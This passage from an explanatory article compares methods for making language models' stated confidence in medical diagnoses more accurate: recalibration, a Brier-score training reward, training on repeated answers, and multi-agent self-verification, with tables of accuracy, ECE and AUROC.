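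The correction can still prevent harm. A doctor who accepts any diagnosis with a stated confidence of at least 90% would have accepted some of GPT-4's before the correction. Afterward, no diagnosis could have a confidence above 73%, so the doctor would check them all. Checking them all is safer when more than half are wrong, but it doesn't save the doctor any work.

Recalibration also works only for cases similar to those used to fit it. A hospital that recalibrated on licensing questions might find that the model is right 89% of the time when it states a confidence of 90, but on the case records it could be right only 42% of the time at the same stated confidence. And if the model writes 95 for nearly every patient, recalibration will still give nearly all of them the same number, which doesn't help distinguish correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

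### Rewarding accurate confidence

Changing the reward during training could in principle improve both calibration and ranking. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from the usual point for a correct answer:

reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. For a diagnosis with a 42% chance of being right, stating 90% earns −0.05 on average and stating 42% earns 0.18. Under the ordinary reward, both earn 0.42.

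A model can't increase its reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. That answer gets a perfect Brier score but a reward of 0, while an honest answer with a probability *p* of being right receives *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, which is never lower. With a logarithmic penalty instead, the honest diagnosis at 42% would receive −0.26 on average, less than the 0 for the deliberately wrong one.

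The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of the multi-paragraph questions. Each question kept both, one or neither of the paragraphs needed to answer it, so the model had to recognise when information was missing, as it would in a consultation. The team also trained the model separately on mathematics. The table compares the ordinary reward with the new one. The classifier is a second language model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are correct.

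| Questions | Reward | Signal | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-paragraph | Ordinary | Stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Multi-paragraph | Ordinary | Answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Multi-paragraph | New | Stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Ordinary | Stated confidence | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | Ordinary | Classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
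| Mathematics | New | Stated confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The new reward made the model's stated confidence, which had been useless, fairly good with almost no loss of accuracy. Still, calibration did not determine how well a score ranked answers. On the multi-paragraph questions, the badly calibrated token probability ranked answers slightly better than the well-calibrated stated confidence. In mathematics, the classifier and the new reward had the same ECE, but the classifier ranked answers much better.

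The model trained on multi-paragraph questions had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 on six kinds of questions that were not in its training data. That is half the ordinary model's error, but large enough to mislead a doctor. None of the test sets was medical, so a hospital would need to measure the benefit on diagnoses before relying on it.

### Training on repeated answers

If agreement is a better signal than stated confidence, a developer could train a model to state its agreement and avoid repeated runs. Cacioli tried something close to this with Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered study. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of correct answers set the training target for its stated confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

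These targets are based on the number of correct answers, so unlike agreement, they require an answer key. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its agreement is 100%, but its target is 5%. The method could therefore teach a model to report low confidence in errors it makes consistently, which agreement cannot reveal. To use it for diagnosis, a developer would need many cases with known diagnoses.

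The registered plan failed. To avoid training on wrong answers, it used only the 1,107 questions for which the most common answer was correct. Nearly all of these had a target of 95%, so the model learned to write 95% regardless of the question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy by 7.6 points, and the plan's rule was to stop if this happened.

Cacioli then restored the discarded questions, a change he had not preregistered, and the AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in random order scored 0.501, so the improvement came from the match between questions and targets. The trained model rated its confidence in almost every answer as either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and 77% of those it rated 95%, so it was still overconfident in the answers a user would trust.

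Accuracy also fell from 57% to 50%, so the training changed the answers as well as the ratings. On MMLU, which was not used in training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. These results come from one small model and an unplanned change to the method, so they need repeating. The practical lesson from the failure is that a model cannot learn when to state low confidence from examples that almost all have high confidence.

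### Verification by several agents

Martinez tested a remedy that needs neither training nor known diagnoses. Four copies of Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to act as specialists in the lungs, heart, nerves and digestive system, answered each question. Each copy then checked its own reasoning with the four factual questions described above. If it started with 90% confidence and one of the four pairs of answers differed, its confidence fell to 0.90 × (1 − 1/4) = 67.5%. The program then combined the specialists' votes, giving more weight to those with higher adjusted confidence.

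The results for 250 MedQA questions, chosen mainly because the specialists disagreed on them, separate the effect of verification from the effect of adding specialists:

| Set-up | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 54.4% | 89.9% | 0.355 | 0.574 | 116 |
| One specialist, verified | 54.4% | 42.4% | 0.178 | 0.556 | 207 |
| Four specialists | 57.2% | 90.5% | 0.336 | 0.587 | 464 |
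| Four specialists, verified | 59.2% | 56.9% | 0.091 | 0.630 | 833 |

Verification alone halved the calibration error (ECE) but slightly lowered the AUROC. It also overcorrected, leaving the single specialist underconfident by 12 points on average. Verification alone lowered the ECE on all four sets of questions but also lowered the AUROC on three. On the fourth, a set of 100 MedQA questions, the AUROC rose from 0.537 to 0.678.

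The full system had a higher AUROC than the single specialist on all four sets, by 0.017 to 0.108. On the 250 MedQA questions, the gain was 0.056. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, each AUROC in the table has a standard error of about 0.036, so a gain of that size could be chance. Even if the gain is real, an AUROC of 0.630 is a weak signal for seven times the computing time. Martinez did not compare the system with ordinary agreement given the same computing time, so repeated answers might have achieved as much.

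The ECE of 0.091 is also less impressive than it looks. Giving every answer a confidence of 57% would have lowered it to about 0.02, even though identical scores can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. But choosing 57% requires knowing the system's accuracy in advance, while verification works without that knowledge.

Verification measures whether the model's facts stay the same with and without its reasoning, so a false claim passes if it appears both times. On the 250 MedMCQA questions, which depend more on recalling facts, adding verification to the four specialists cut their accuracy from 46.8% to 44.0%. Martinez suggests checking each claim against medical literature instead, which could expose these consistent errors.
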